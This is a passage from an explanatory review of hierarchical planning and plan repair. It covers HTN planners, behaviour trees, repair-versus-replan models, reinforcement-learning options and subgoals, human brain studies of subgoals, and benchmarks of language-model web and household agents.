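Task networks are still useful despite this result, because people usually write methods to guide a planner quickly to a plan. Alford (2013), in *Search Complexities for HTN Planning*, translated such methods into a form that an ordinary planner could use, and found that even small and incomplete sets of methods could greatly improve its performance. A more common problem is that a useful method is missing. If a friend offers the traveller a lift to the airport, a planner without a method for lifts cannot use the offer.

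### Trees that keep checking

SHOP produces a finished list of actions, so another program has to detect when one fails. A behaviour tree keeps its steps and alternatives active while the agent acts. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, trace these trees to computer games, where programmers used them to control characters, and describe their later use in robots.

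The root of a behavior tree repeatedly sends out a signal called a tick. Each node that receives a tick returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node implements a series of steps. It ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that fails or is still running, so it succeeds only if all of them do. A fallback node implements alternatives. It also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first that succeeds or is still running, and fails only if all of them fail.

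Unlike the test-operate-test-exit unit, these nodes can exit on failure. A programmer can also add a node that limits how many times its child can fail, which would stop the endless hammering at a bent nail.

Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of an agent that wants to be inside a house. They build its tree backwards from this goal, adding actions that would meet each unmet condition. At each tick, the tree goes through these cases in order:

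| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| It is inside the house | Nothing, because it has succeeded |
| The door is open | Goes inside |
| The door is closed but unlocked | Opens the door |
| The door is locked but weak, and the agent has a crowbar | Breaks the door open |
| None of these | Reports failure |

If somebody unlocks the door while the agent is using the crowbar, the next tick reaches "opens the door" first and the agent stops breaking the door. It needs no special rule to return to the preferred route, because every tick starts again from the top. Similarly, the burglar in another of their examples fights the police only while it can't escape, and switches to escaping as soon as a route opens.

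Programmers can save effort with nodes that record which children have already succeeded or failed, but these nodes do not recheck those children while a later one is running. A fallback node with memory would not check the lock again until the attempt with the crowbar had ended. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend memory only where nothing unexpected will undo earlier work, as on a tightly controlled production line.

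Constant checking can also make an agent switch too often. A robot that recharges whenever its battery is below 20 per cent charges to just over 20 per cent, returns to work, and almost immediately goes back to the charger. Colledanchise and Ögren solve this by making the robot charge to 100 per cent once it has started, so that it returns to work only when work is clearly possible again.

The order of the alternatives is usually fixed. Colledanchise and Ögren suggest starting with the action most likely to succeed, though this would make the dog at the fence dig before trying the gate. They acknowledge that costs also matter, and treat how best to combine likelihood of success, cost and time as an open problem.

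### When a detail overturns the plan

A planner may choose an abstract plan, such as flying to another city, before working out details like how the traveller will get to the airport. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if the planner can fill in the details of every abstract plan without going back to change it. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this a strong requirement that is not often met in practice.

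*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) sets out conditions under which a planner can fill in the actions of an abstract plan one at a time without ever backtracking. This saves search the same way independent subgoals do, but it works only if the choices don't affect each other.

In the travel example, the traveller pays for both airport transfers from the same 50 euros. If the bus to the airport stops running, the traveller has to take a taxi, which leaves too little money for the second transfer, also by taxi. The planner then has to give up the flight too, although nothing is wrong with it, so a small blockage near the bottom of the hierarchy changes a choice at the top.

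In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, Bacchus and Yang (1992) modelled hierarchies in which each abstract plan has some probability of being filled in successfully. They found that planning at an abstract level first greatly speeds up the search when this probability is very high or very low, but not necessarily when it is in between. One likely reason is that abstract plans fail early when the probability is very low, but often survive several levels of detail before failing when it is in the middle range.

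Whoever writes the methods can sometimes prevent the problem by moving a detail up the hierarchy. Without the shuttle, the two transfers cost at least 25 euros in total. If having 25 euros were a condition of flying when the shuttle isn't running, the planner would immediately reject the flight for a traveller with 20 euros. But this works only for problems the writer foresees, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) also notes that downward refinement can rarely be guaranteed in actual planning problems.

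### Repairing the traveller's plan

The hierarchy also helps when a finished plan breaks, because it records which task each action belongs to. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, describe how the program IPyHOPPER uses this record. Suppose that the traveller, whose plan is to take the bus, the flight and a taxi, learns that the bus isn't running. The hotel has meanwhile started its shuttle. IPyHOPPER would repair the plan as follows:

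1. The failed action is the bus ride, and the task above it is "get to the airport". IPyHOPPER plans this task again from the current state and chooses the taxi for 40 euros.
2. It simulates the rest of the plan. The flight still works, but the traveller has only 10 euros for the second taxi.
3. It therefore starts another repair at the task above that taxi, "get from the other airport to the hotel", and chooses the shuttle.
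4. It simulates the plan again and reaches the end, so the repair is complete.

The traveller keeps the flight and changes both transfers. If the traveller had only 35 euros, neither way of getting to the airport would work. IPyHOPPER would then move up to the next task, "get to the hotel", and choose the train, because flying would fail again for the same reason. The repair would then have replaced the whole plan, as full replanning would.

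Full replanning starts from "get to the hotel" in both cases. A planner that tried the same methods in the same order would find the same two trips here. But a planner that looked for the best new trip might choose the train even when the flight was still possible, and somebody waiting for the traveller at the other airport would be in the wrong place.

Planning researchers also disagree about what counts as a repair. Suppose the flight is cancelled after the traveller has reached the airport. IPyHOPPER can add the train journey to the bus ride already taken. Another approach, which Zaidins and colleagues call REWRITE, accepts a repair only if the methods could have produced the entire sequence of actions, including those already taken. No method includes a trip to the airport followed by a train journey, so REWRITE would reject this repair.

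This strictness mattered when Zaidins and colleagues tested the programs on three sets of standard planning problems with random disturbances. In one set, a satellite's instrument could lose its calibration before making an observation. IPyHOPPER calibrated it again, but REWRITE could not, because the methods never produced two calibrations without an observation between them.

IPyHOPPER checks whether each remaining action is still possible, but not whether the reason for choosing it still holds. Suppose a driver plans to fit snow chains because there is snow on the road, and then the snow melts. The driver can still fit the chains, so IPyHOPPER detects no failure and keeps the step, much as the mice kept running to where the edge of a missing wall had been. A third program, SHOPFixer, also checks the conditions of the methods, so it would detect that the plan needs repair.

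SHOPFixer records how later parts of a plan depend on earlier actions, and uses this record to jump back to a relevant choice. IPyHOPPER undoes its latest choice first, whether or not that choice caused the failure. This makes it quick on small problems but slow on some harder ones. On the last of 20 problems about planetary rovers, SHOPFixer repaired every broken plan within the 300-second limit, while IPyHOPPER repaired 36 per cent.

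### Replanning, repair and editing compared

In September 2026, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three ways of changing a travel itinerary when flights, hotels or attractions become unavailable:

- In full replanning, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a program called Z3 searches for a complete itinerary that satisfies them.
- In hierarchical repair, IPyHOPPER changes the affected part of the old itinerary and climbs to higher tasks if necessary. It uses no language model.
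- In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes single items and leaves the rest alone.

The test included 500 itineraries with one disruption. Of these, 375 could be repaired, and for the other 125 the correct response was to report that the traveller's requirements could no longer be met. Another 200 itineraries had two or three disruptions at once, and all could be repaired. The table gives the share of cases each approach handled correctly. The last two columns cover only successful repairs after two or three disruptions.

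| Approach | One disruption | Several disruptions | Average changes | Old itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 85.5% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning with Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 84.0% | 9.0 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |
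| Local editing with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing with Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.2 | 86% |

After several disruptions, replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate. After a single disruption, it handled 485 cases correctly and hierarchical repair handled 484, but hierarchical repair made only one change on average, compared with 6.6 for replanning. The difference was similar on the 346 itineraries that both repaired after one disruption, where replanning made 6.8 changes on average and hierarchical repair made one, so hierarchical repair didn't make fewer changes just because it succeeded on easier cases.

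Local editing did best in only a few comparisons. With DeepSeek, it repaired fewer itineraries than replanning after single disruptions (318 against 338), but it handled more cases correctly overall because it recognised all 125 impossible cases, while replanning recognised 85. When a flight and an attraction were both unavailable, local editing with DeepSeek had the most successes, with 46 out of 50, against 44 for replanning with Gemini. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction were all unavailable, local editing with Gemini repaired only 19 of 50 itineraries, compared with 46 for replanning with the same model.

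Small edits to a plan could also take a lot of computation. With Gemini, local editing used about 23,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) for a single disruption, while replanning used about 1,400. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds, but after several disruptions it ran for the full 300 seconds in 12 of 200 cases. Those 12 cases account for 18 seconds of its 20-second average.

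The benchmark compares particular programs more than general strategies. The replanning program checked up to 25 combinations of resources and did not try to keep the old itinerary. A replanner that looked for the most similar valid itinerary would probably have made fewer changes. The programs also had different limits on time and attempts, and the itineraries differed between groups of cases with different combinations of disruptions. Yuan and colleagues therefore confined their recommendations to the programs and conditions they tested.

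### When to repair, replan or abandon

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proposed a general rule for this choice in November 2026. The rule depends on the depth of the damage, *d*, which is the share of the plan's remaining actions that the disruption affects. This includes actions that depend on a broken one. If *n* actions remain, the three responses have these payoffs:

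| Response | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Repair | *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − σ*n*δᵣ(*d*) |
| Replan | *V* − *c*ₚ − σ*n*δₚ |
| Abandon | *W* |

*V* is the value of the best new plan, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repairing costs *c*ᵣ and changes the plan by δᵣ per remaining action, while replanning costs *c*ₚ and changes it by δₚ. The "stability price" σ is the loss each change causes to people or other agents who rely on the old plan. *W* is the value of giving up and doing something else.

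Tewari assumes that as the damage to a plan gets deeper, repair takes more effort, produces a worse plan and changes more of the old one. He also assumes that repair never changes more of the old plan than replanning does, and that repairing a completely destroyed plan is no better than replanning. Under these assumptions, there is at most one depth of damage at which replanning becomes better than repair. If replanning is worth less than *W*, the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan as long as repair is worth more than *W*, and otherwise abandon the goal.

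Even if a new plan would otherwise be the better choice, the agent should keep the repaired plan if the stability price is at least

σ* = (Δ(*d*) + *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *c*ₚ) / (*n*(δₚ − δᵣ(*d*)))

The numerator is what the agent loses by repairing instead of replanning, and the denominator is the number of changes it avoids. In Tewari's numerical example, 30 actions remain and replanning uses 3 units. If half of the plan is damaged, repair uses about 2.6 units but produces a plan worth 2.8 units less, which leaves the agent 2.4 units worse off than replanning would. Replanning would make 24 changes and repair 3.75, so repair avoids 20.25 changes. The agent should therefore keep the repaired plan if others lose at least 2.4 / 20.25, or about 0.12 units, from each change.

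With no penalty for changing the plan, the agent in this example should replan once the damage exceeds about 32 per cent of the plan. A penalty of 0.25 units per change raises the threshold to about 65 per cent. Above 0.67 units per change, repair is better than replanning at every depth.

The structure of a plan also affects whether to repair it or replan. If each of the 30 actions depends on the one before it, breaking a random action affects 15.5 actions on average, or 52 per cent of the plan. If the plan consists of three independent chains of ten actions, the average falls to 5.5 actions, or 18 per cent. With a threshold of 32 per cent, average damage would lead to replanning for the first plan and repair for the second. These figures are upper estimates, because a good substitute can leave the later actions intact. For example, replacing the traveller's bus with a taxi doesn't affect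 the flight if the traveller can still pay for the rest of the trip.

Tewari finds that when replanning is free (*c*ₚ = 0), the only reason to keep the old plan is that others depend on it. If nobody does, a new plan gives the agent the full value *V*, while any repair that costs something or produces a worse plan gives it less. In the numerical example with half the plan damaged and free replanning, the agent should keep the repaired plan only if each change costs others at least 0.27 units.

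This conclusion follows closely from the assumptions, because Tewari defines *V* as the value of the best plan available after the disruption, so a repaired plan can never be better than a new one. He notes an exception in which small repairs are free and don't make the plan worse, so the agent has no reason to prefer a new plan after minor damage.

Replanning failed in many of Yuan and colleagues' cases, and it may fail even when it costs nothing to run. Tewari includes this risk in an extension of the model. Suppose that replanning succeeds 85.5 per cent of the time, as it did with DeepSeek after several disruptions, and that a failure leaves the agent with an alternative worth 20 units instead of a plan worth 40. The risk then adds 0.145 × 20 = 2.9 units to the cost of replanning. In the example without a stability price, this raises the total cost from 3 to 5.9 units and the threshold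 from 32 to 53 per cent, if repair always succeeds. An agent may therefore have good reason to keep a plan that nobody else relies on, unless replanning is reliable and has a low cost.

Tewari did not test the rule on real agents. His numerical checks confirm that the results follow from the model, but not that the model describes actual planning well. Yuan and colleagues' results support the assumption that repair changes less than replanning. They also found that replanning with Gemini outperformed repair after several disruptions, which is consistent with the theory. But Tewari did not use their data to estimate any of the model's quantities.

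Tewari also extended the model to plans that suffer one disruption after another. If every revision carries a penalty, the agent should tolerate small problems and keep following a plan that it would not choose if it were starting over. Like the robot that charges its battery fully before returning to work, it avoids switching at every small change. He assumes that each repair also makes the plan a little harder to work with, an effect he calls "patch debt". If this debt grows large enough, the agent should stop patching the plan and make a new one.

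## Learned subgoals in reinforcement learning

A task-network planner depends on people to write its methods. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. It estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from that situation onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Learning is slow when the reward is many small movements away, so researchers often give the agent longer courses of action that each lead to a subgoal.

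### Options and the four rooms

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a course of action an option. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

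An agent might start an option for opening a door wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop when the door is open. A single movement is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so the agent can choose between short and long courses of action in the same way.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms arranged in a ring, with a doorway between each room and the next. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the chosen direction two times in three and otherwise in one of the other directions. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Every room has two options, one for each doorway. The agent can start an option anywhere in the room, and the option follows the shortest path to its doorway and ends once the agent is out of the room.

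These options make planning faster. The planner calculates values in rounds, working outwards from the goal. If the goal is in a doorway and the planner considers only single movements, after two rounds it has values only for cells within two moves of the goal. With the doorway options, it has values for every cell in all four rooms after two rounds. If the goal is in the middle of a room, the agent also needs single movements, because the doorway options can't stop there.

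### A closed doorway

Sutton and colleagues did not close any of the doorways, but their rules determine what would happen if a doorway turned into wall while the agent was heading for it. The agent would reach the cell in front of the doorway, try to move into it and stay where it was. It would keep trying, because the option never stops inside the room. Sometimes it would slip to one side, and the policy would bring it back. The option would end only if a long run of slips carried the agent out through the other doorway.

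The option's test for success is whether the agent has left the room. Like the test-operate-test-exit unit, the option has no exit for failure. Its termination condition depends only on the current state, which doesn't record how many attempts have failed. Sutton and colleagues also allow options that stop after a certain time, but these have to keep track of what has happened since they started.

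Whether the agent learns anything at the closed doorway depends on its learning method. The simplest method updates an option's value only when the option ends, so an agent stuck there learns nothing. Another method, intra-option learning, updates the value after every movement. If we ignore the slips, each failed attempt changes the option's value *Q* in the cell in front of the doorway as follows:

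*Q* ← *Q* + α(γ*Q* − *Q*) = *Q* × (1 − α(1 − γ))

The discount γ reduces the value of a reward for every move it is delayed, and α sets how fast the agent learns. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.25, the value falls by 2.5 per cent with each attempt.

Suppose the goal is worth 1 and was 5 moves away through this doorway before it closed, but is 15 moves away through the other. The closed doorway starts with a value of 0.9^5, or 0.59, and the other has a value of 0.9^15, or 0.21. The first value falls below the second after 42 failed attempts. This is much like Hull's account of the rat in a blind alley, where a habit weakens until a competing one is stronger. Even after those 42 attempts, an agent that always finishes its options would not switch doorways.

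### When to interrupt an option

Sutton and colleagues therefore considered an agent that, at every step, compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again from its present state, and stops the option if choosing again is worth more. They proved that this doesn't make the policy worse from any state, and makes it better from every state from which the agent has some chance of stopping an option early. This is because the agent behaves as it would have until the interruption, then switches to a choice with a higher expected reward.

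In one example, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which goes straight to a landmark. The journey takes 600 steps if the agent reaches each landmark on its route before turning towards the next. With interruption, it turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, and the journey takes 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425. Interruption needs little extra computation because the agent has already calculated the values it compares.

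But those values have to be correct for the current environment. When the doorway closes, the agent still has its old values of 0.59 and 0.21, so under the rule it keeps trying the closed doorway. Even the 42 failed attempts correct the value in only one cell. If the agent then takes a step towards the other doorway, the closed one still has its old value of 0.53 in the new cell, compared with 0.23 for the open one, so the agent turns back. It has to correct the values cell by cell before it can leave. An agent with a map could instead delete the doorway from the map, recalculate all its values and leave at once. Likewise, interruption would help the mice that kept running to a remembered edge only if they valued the direct route correctly.

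Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, notes that interrupting subtasks also requires more exploration and memory. An agent that always finishes its subtasks needs high-level values only for the states where a subtask can start or end. An agent that can interrupt them also needs values for all the states in between.

### Finding bottlenecks

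In the four rooms, the researchers chose the doorways as subgoals, but an agent can also look for subgoals in its own experience. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed in 2001 that it should look for states it often visits on successful runs but not on unsuccessful ones. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs towards a goal in the next room, and 10 succeed. It visits its starting cell on all 20 runs, and the doorway on all 10 successful runs and one unsuccessful run. The doorway is the better subgoal, even though the agent visits the starting cell more often. The last few cells before the goal would also pass this test, so the agent needs another rule to exclude them.

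Other methods search the layout for bottlenecks, states that link regions with many internal connections but few connections to each other. Bottlenecks also seem to matter when people plan. Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, note that it takes less effort to represent a journey as a sequence of lines than as a sequence of stations. The subgoals are then the stations where passengers change lines. According to *Learning to Decompose*, people consistently prefer certain subgoals in networks of states, and artificial neural networks that learn to find routes through them develop similar preferences.

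Many routes pass through a bottleneck, which makes it a good subgoal but also makes a blockage there the most harmful. Suppose that two rooms of 25 cells each share a single doorway. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of cells, 625 have one cell in each room, and closing the doorway makes travel between the cells in those pairs impossible. Blocking a cell in the middle of one room only adds two moves to some journeys between the remaining cells.

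The ring of four rooms is less fragile. If one doorway closes, the agent can still reach every room, although the rooms on either side of that doorway are now three doorways apart instead of one. If a second closes, it can no longer reach some of them. A method that looks for states on every successful route tends to find steps that have no alternative. An agent that has always used the same doorway may also know little about the others when it needs them.

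### When the nearer exit is the wrong one

Even when every subgoal is reachable, pursuing each one efficiently can produce an inefficient whole. Dietterich gives the example of a robot in the left-hand room of a small maze, with the goal in the right-hand room. Two doors connect the rooms, and every move costs 1. The programmer divides the task into leaving the left-hand room and then going to the goal. The remaining distance to the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. For a robot that starts 3 moves from the upper door and 1 move from the lower one, the routes compare as follows:

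| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 1 | 6 | 7 |

If the first subtask is only to leave the room, its best policy is to take the lower door, and the second subtask then takes the shortest path from there. Dietterich calls the result recursively optimal, because each subtask has the best policy for its own goal, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best overall policy that the hierarchy allows. In this example, that policy takes the upper door unless the lower one is more than four moves nearer.

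Dietterich's learning method aims for recursive optimality so that the agent can learn each subtask without considering what it is for, then reuse it elsewhere. The programmer can correct the robot's choice with pseudo-rewards, rewards that count only within a subtask. If the pseudo-reward is −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, leaving by the upper door is worth −5 and leaving by the lower one is worth −7, so the robot chooses the upper door.

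This solution requires the programmer to know the values in advance, and a blockage can make them wrong. If an obstacle in the right-hand room increased the distance from the upper door to 9 moves, the total would be 12, but the robot would still leave by that door because nothing would have failed in the left-hand room to make it change. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin developed a way to update the values automatically, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly and may take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy.

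A badly defined subtask can also trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the robot can move back to the left, and the programmer defines the second subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most places, the quickest way to finish is to go back through a door. The robot then has to leave the left-hand room again, and it can go back and forth forever while completing every subtask. Dietterich fixes this by counting only reaching the goal as success.

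### Targets that cannot be reached

Some agents produce their own subgoals with a generator, a learned model that proposes states to aim for. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when these states are unreachable. In one of its test worlds, an agent has to cross a grid with lava, find a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The agent cannot drop either item after picking it up.

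Some of the generator's targets are permanently unreachable because they are not possible states of the world, such as a grid without the agent in it. Others are real states that the agent cannot reach from where it is now. After picking up the sword, for example, it can never again be in a state where it has only the shield. The agent may still pursue such a target, for three reasons:

1. The generator learns to produce states that resemble those the agent has seen, which does not ensure that the agent can reach them.
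2. The planner values a target by the rewards it expects on the way and after arrival. An unreachable target can therefore seem valuable.
3. Many agents learn to judge distances by treating states they have already reached as if they had been the target. They get few or no examples of targets they cannot reach.

Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that learns how many moves the agent needs to reach a target *g* from a state *s*. After each move to a new state *s*′, it updates its estimate:

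*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*)

*D* is zero once the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the run ends first. For a target three moves away, the estimate settles at 3. If the target is unreachable, the count never reaches zero, so each update pushes the estimate higher. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of moves rather than a single estimate, so the agent can reject targets that it is unlikely to reach in time. It can then generate another target or explore at random.

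The evaluator also needs examples of unreachable targets. Half of its training targets came from the same run, a quarter from other runs of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. The agent may have picked up the shield first in one run and the sword first in another. Pairing states from these two runs teaches the evaluator that the agent can have only the shield, but not after it has picked up the sword.

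In the sword-and-shield world, about 3 per cent of one generator's targets were impossible states and about 5 per cent were real states that the agent couldn't reach. These errors matter more when an agent plans several subgoals in advance. If each subgoal had an independent 8 per cent chance of being unreachable, 34 per cent of plans with five subgoals would contain at least one unreachable subgoal. The planner may do worse, because it chooses the targets that seem best, and these may include unreachable ones it has overvalued.

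Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator with two existing agents that plan through subgoals, Skipper and LEAP. In 20 independent runs, they trained the agents on 50 tasks and tested them on new ones. With the evaluator, both agents pursued significantly fewer unreachable targets and performed better on the new tasks. A third agent, Dyna, which learns from imagined experience, also improved significantly when the evaluator rejected imagined states that the agent could not reach in one move. The gains appear as curves in the main text, without an overall percentage. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, also reports significant improvements in several types of agent.

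These were small, artificial worlds in which the researchers could calculate exactly which states were reachable. The evaluator estimates what the agent can reach with its current policy, so it could reject a good target that the agent hasn't yet learned to reach. If a doorway closed after training, the evaluator would wrongly accept targets beyond it until new experience corrected its estimates.

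### Progress signals in the human brain

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a person uses subgoals, because a policy without hierarchy can produce the same actions. In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) therefore looked for brain responses to unexpected changes in the distance to a subgoal. Participants steered a truck on a screen to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

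In the most important trials, the package moved further from the truck but closer to the house, so the whole journey stayed the same length. For example, it might start 4 units from the truck and 8 from the house, then jump to 7 from the truck and 5 from the house. An agent that learned only from progress towards the final goal would register no change, but one that also gave itself a pseudo-reward for reaching the package would register a setback.

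The researchers compared these jumps with others that changed neither distance. In nine people, jumps away from the truck produced a brain wave similar to the one that follows disappointing feedback. In brain scans of another 30 people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to unexpected bad outcomes, increased with the size of the setback. In a third group of 14, jumps towards the truck increased activity in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpected rewards, but not in the left.

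Reaching the package might have been rewarding in itself, in which case ordinary reinforcement learning could explain these responses. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues let 22 people choose between two packages. The total distance strongly influenced their choices, but the distance to the package had no significant effect. This supports the idea of a separate signal for subgoals, although the groups were small and the same brain regions also respond to other events. The package was always reachable, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person has to give up a subgoal.

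According to a commentary by Liang and Klein-Flügge, *When breaking down helps you move forward* (2026), Grossman and colleagues (2026, *Neuron*) showed that people pursue goals hierarchically and identified brain computations that may support this. *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, used brain scans of 29 people doing a task with a sequence of subgoals. The researchers could identify a person's current subgoal from activity in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and this activity persisted over time. They also found signals in the frontal cortex that matched the values calculated by a model that plans through subgoals.

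*Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior* (Aenugu, 2026), a conference poster, reports that different brain systems represent goals and subgoals. The 29 participants could move freely between goals, and their commitment to one depended on "momentum", which combines how much progress they had made with how fast they were making it. Under the interruption rule, an agent decides whether to leave based only on what it can still gain. Past progress matters only if it leaves less to do or helps predict what will happen next, so a person with a lot of momentum might persist at a closed door longer than someone following the rule would.

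## Language-model agents that plan by subgoals

A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn its subgoals from experience or get them from a programmer. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text, can write a plausible list of subgoals for a task it has never attempted. To find the cheapest red T-shirt in an online shop, for example, it might propose searching for red T-shirts, filtering them by price and selecting the top result.

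Agents built around such models usually work in a loop:

1. The model writes a list of subgoals.
2. It works on the current subgoal with tools, such as commands that click a link or move a robot's arm.
3. The same model, or another program, judges whether the agent has reached the subgoal.
4. If so, the agent moves on. If not, it tries again, revises the plan or writes a new one.

The judgement in the third step is the achievement test. PLANEX checked a list of exact facts, but here the test is often a language model's reading of a web page or a picture. Unlike a task-network planner, the agent has no list of methods, so it can propose a route that no programmer wrote down, but also one that doesn't exist, such as logging in with a made-up password.

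### A web task that gets stuck

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, give the example of an agent that has to find the deals for Great Escape, a theme park, on the website of its owner, Six Flags. The agent used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It planned to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. This is how it worked on selecting the park:

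| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Searches Google for deals on the Six Flags site | Works |
| Clicks a link to deals at another park, Great Adventure | Works |
| Goes to a page called "National Sites" | Works |
| Chooses "Great Escape Park" from a menu | Fails |
| Clicks the menu | Works |
| Chooses "Great Escape Park" again | Fails |
| Clicks the menu again | Works |
| Chooses "Great Escape Park" a third time | Fails |

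The achievement test then correctly showed that the agent had not selected the park. The agent's instructions prohibited repeating its last action, but alternating between two actions satisfies that rule. A limit on failed attempts at the whole subgoal would have stopped the loop.

Another route, in a plan based on human annotations, went to the park's own page and then to its ticket store without using the menu. The model had also written a plan in ordinary English, which told the agent to look for offers under tickets or prices if the site had no deals section. But this plan also began by selecting the park with a control on the site, so the fallback would not help if that control was blocked. Similarly, path 2 in Tolman and Honzik's maze was no use to a rat when the block was on the stretch it shared with path 1.

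The agent could also have looked for the deals on a different website. Researchers score this move differently. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the goal as achieved if an agent that meets a login wall gets the correct result from another source, but not if it only reports the wall clearly. Aghzal and colleagues count leaving the required site as off-task behaviour. Another site is a real alternative only if the user doesn't need the information to come from the original site.

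### Separating the plan from its execution

Aghzal and colleagues tested three small models from 2025 as agents on 104 tasks on live websites. To find out whether the agents failed because of bad plans or bad execution, the researchers gave them plans based on subgoals that human experts had marked as essential. The agents then only had to carry out the plans.

| Model | Tasks completed with human plans | Actions that changed nothing on the page |
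|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 36.4% | 34% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 29.2% | about 25% |
| gemini-flash-2.5 | 17.3% | 41% |

Even with good subgoals, the best agent reached every subgoal in only 38.5 per cent of the plans, which had three subgoals on average. If each subgoal had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 73 per cent, because 0.73³ is about 0.39.

The models' own plans caused less trouble. The plans gpt-5-nano wrote in PDDL worked almost as well as the human ones. PDDL is a formal notation that, like STRIPS, gives each action preconditions and effects. The model's English plans did worse and were longer, averaging 5.5 subgoals compared with 4.4 in PDDL.

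Aghzal and colleagues concluded that execution was the main bottleneck. About a third of gpt-5-nano's direct jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. In one task, an agent that had to filter for the "Safety department" clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. These agents read pages only as text, and all three models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

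When a subgoal failed repeatedly, the agent could replan. The model classified the old plan as salvageable or not. If it was salvageable, the model continued from the last successful subgoal; otherwise it started again. Either way, it rewrote all the remaining subgoals, so neither option repaired only the failed subgoal.

One round of replanning substantially improved gpt-5-nano's results but helped gemini-flash-2.5 very little. The new plans were less like the human ones. In PDDL, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 68 to 59 per cent. The new plans may have worked better because the model had by then seen more of the site, but a second attempt at the task could have helped even with the old plan. Aghzal and colleagues allowed only one round, so their results don't show whether an agent would keep improving or start repeating its failures.

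### Changing only the failed subgoal

In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a more local repair on simulated household robots. Their planner divides a task into two to five subgoals and keeps a separate block of steps for each. Suppose a robot has to put a potato in the fridge and then turn off a lamp, but finds the fridge closed. SAGE works out the current state from the completed steps, then prompts the language model for new steps for the fridge only and keeps the lamp steps as they were. A short program, rather than the language model, checks the new steps against rules such as "open a container before putting something in it".

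Bui and colleagues interrupted each task with one artificial failure. SAGE, which repairs plans locally, recovered every time, as did the planners that replaced the whole remaining plan. SAGE used 1.18 calls to the language model on average, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for the others. On longer tasks with several goals, it used up to 3.3 times fewer calls.

The saving depends on the later subgoals still being possible. When SAGE repairs a subgoal, it checks the new steps but not the blocks that follow. If a repair used up something a later subgoal needed, SAGE would detect this only when it reached that subgoal. IPyHOPPER, by contrast, simulates the rest of the plan.

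SAGE's initial plans also covered more of the task. The table gives the share of required objects that each plan included, for tasks with two or three goals. The models are small open ones from 2024.

| Model | Planner using one call | Hierarchical planner with examples | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| Mistral NeMo (12B) | 0.570 | 0.824 | 0.880 |
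| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.902 |

Bui and colleagues report that SAGE gained 0.06 to 0.23 over the hierarchical planner. With Llama, however, the simpler planner was the stronger baseline, and SAGE beat it by only 0.10. Over the stronger baseline for each model, SAGE's gains range from 0.06 to 0.12. On single-goal tasks, SAGE did no better than the hierarchical planner.

### A stack of recovery subgoals

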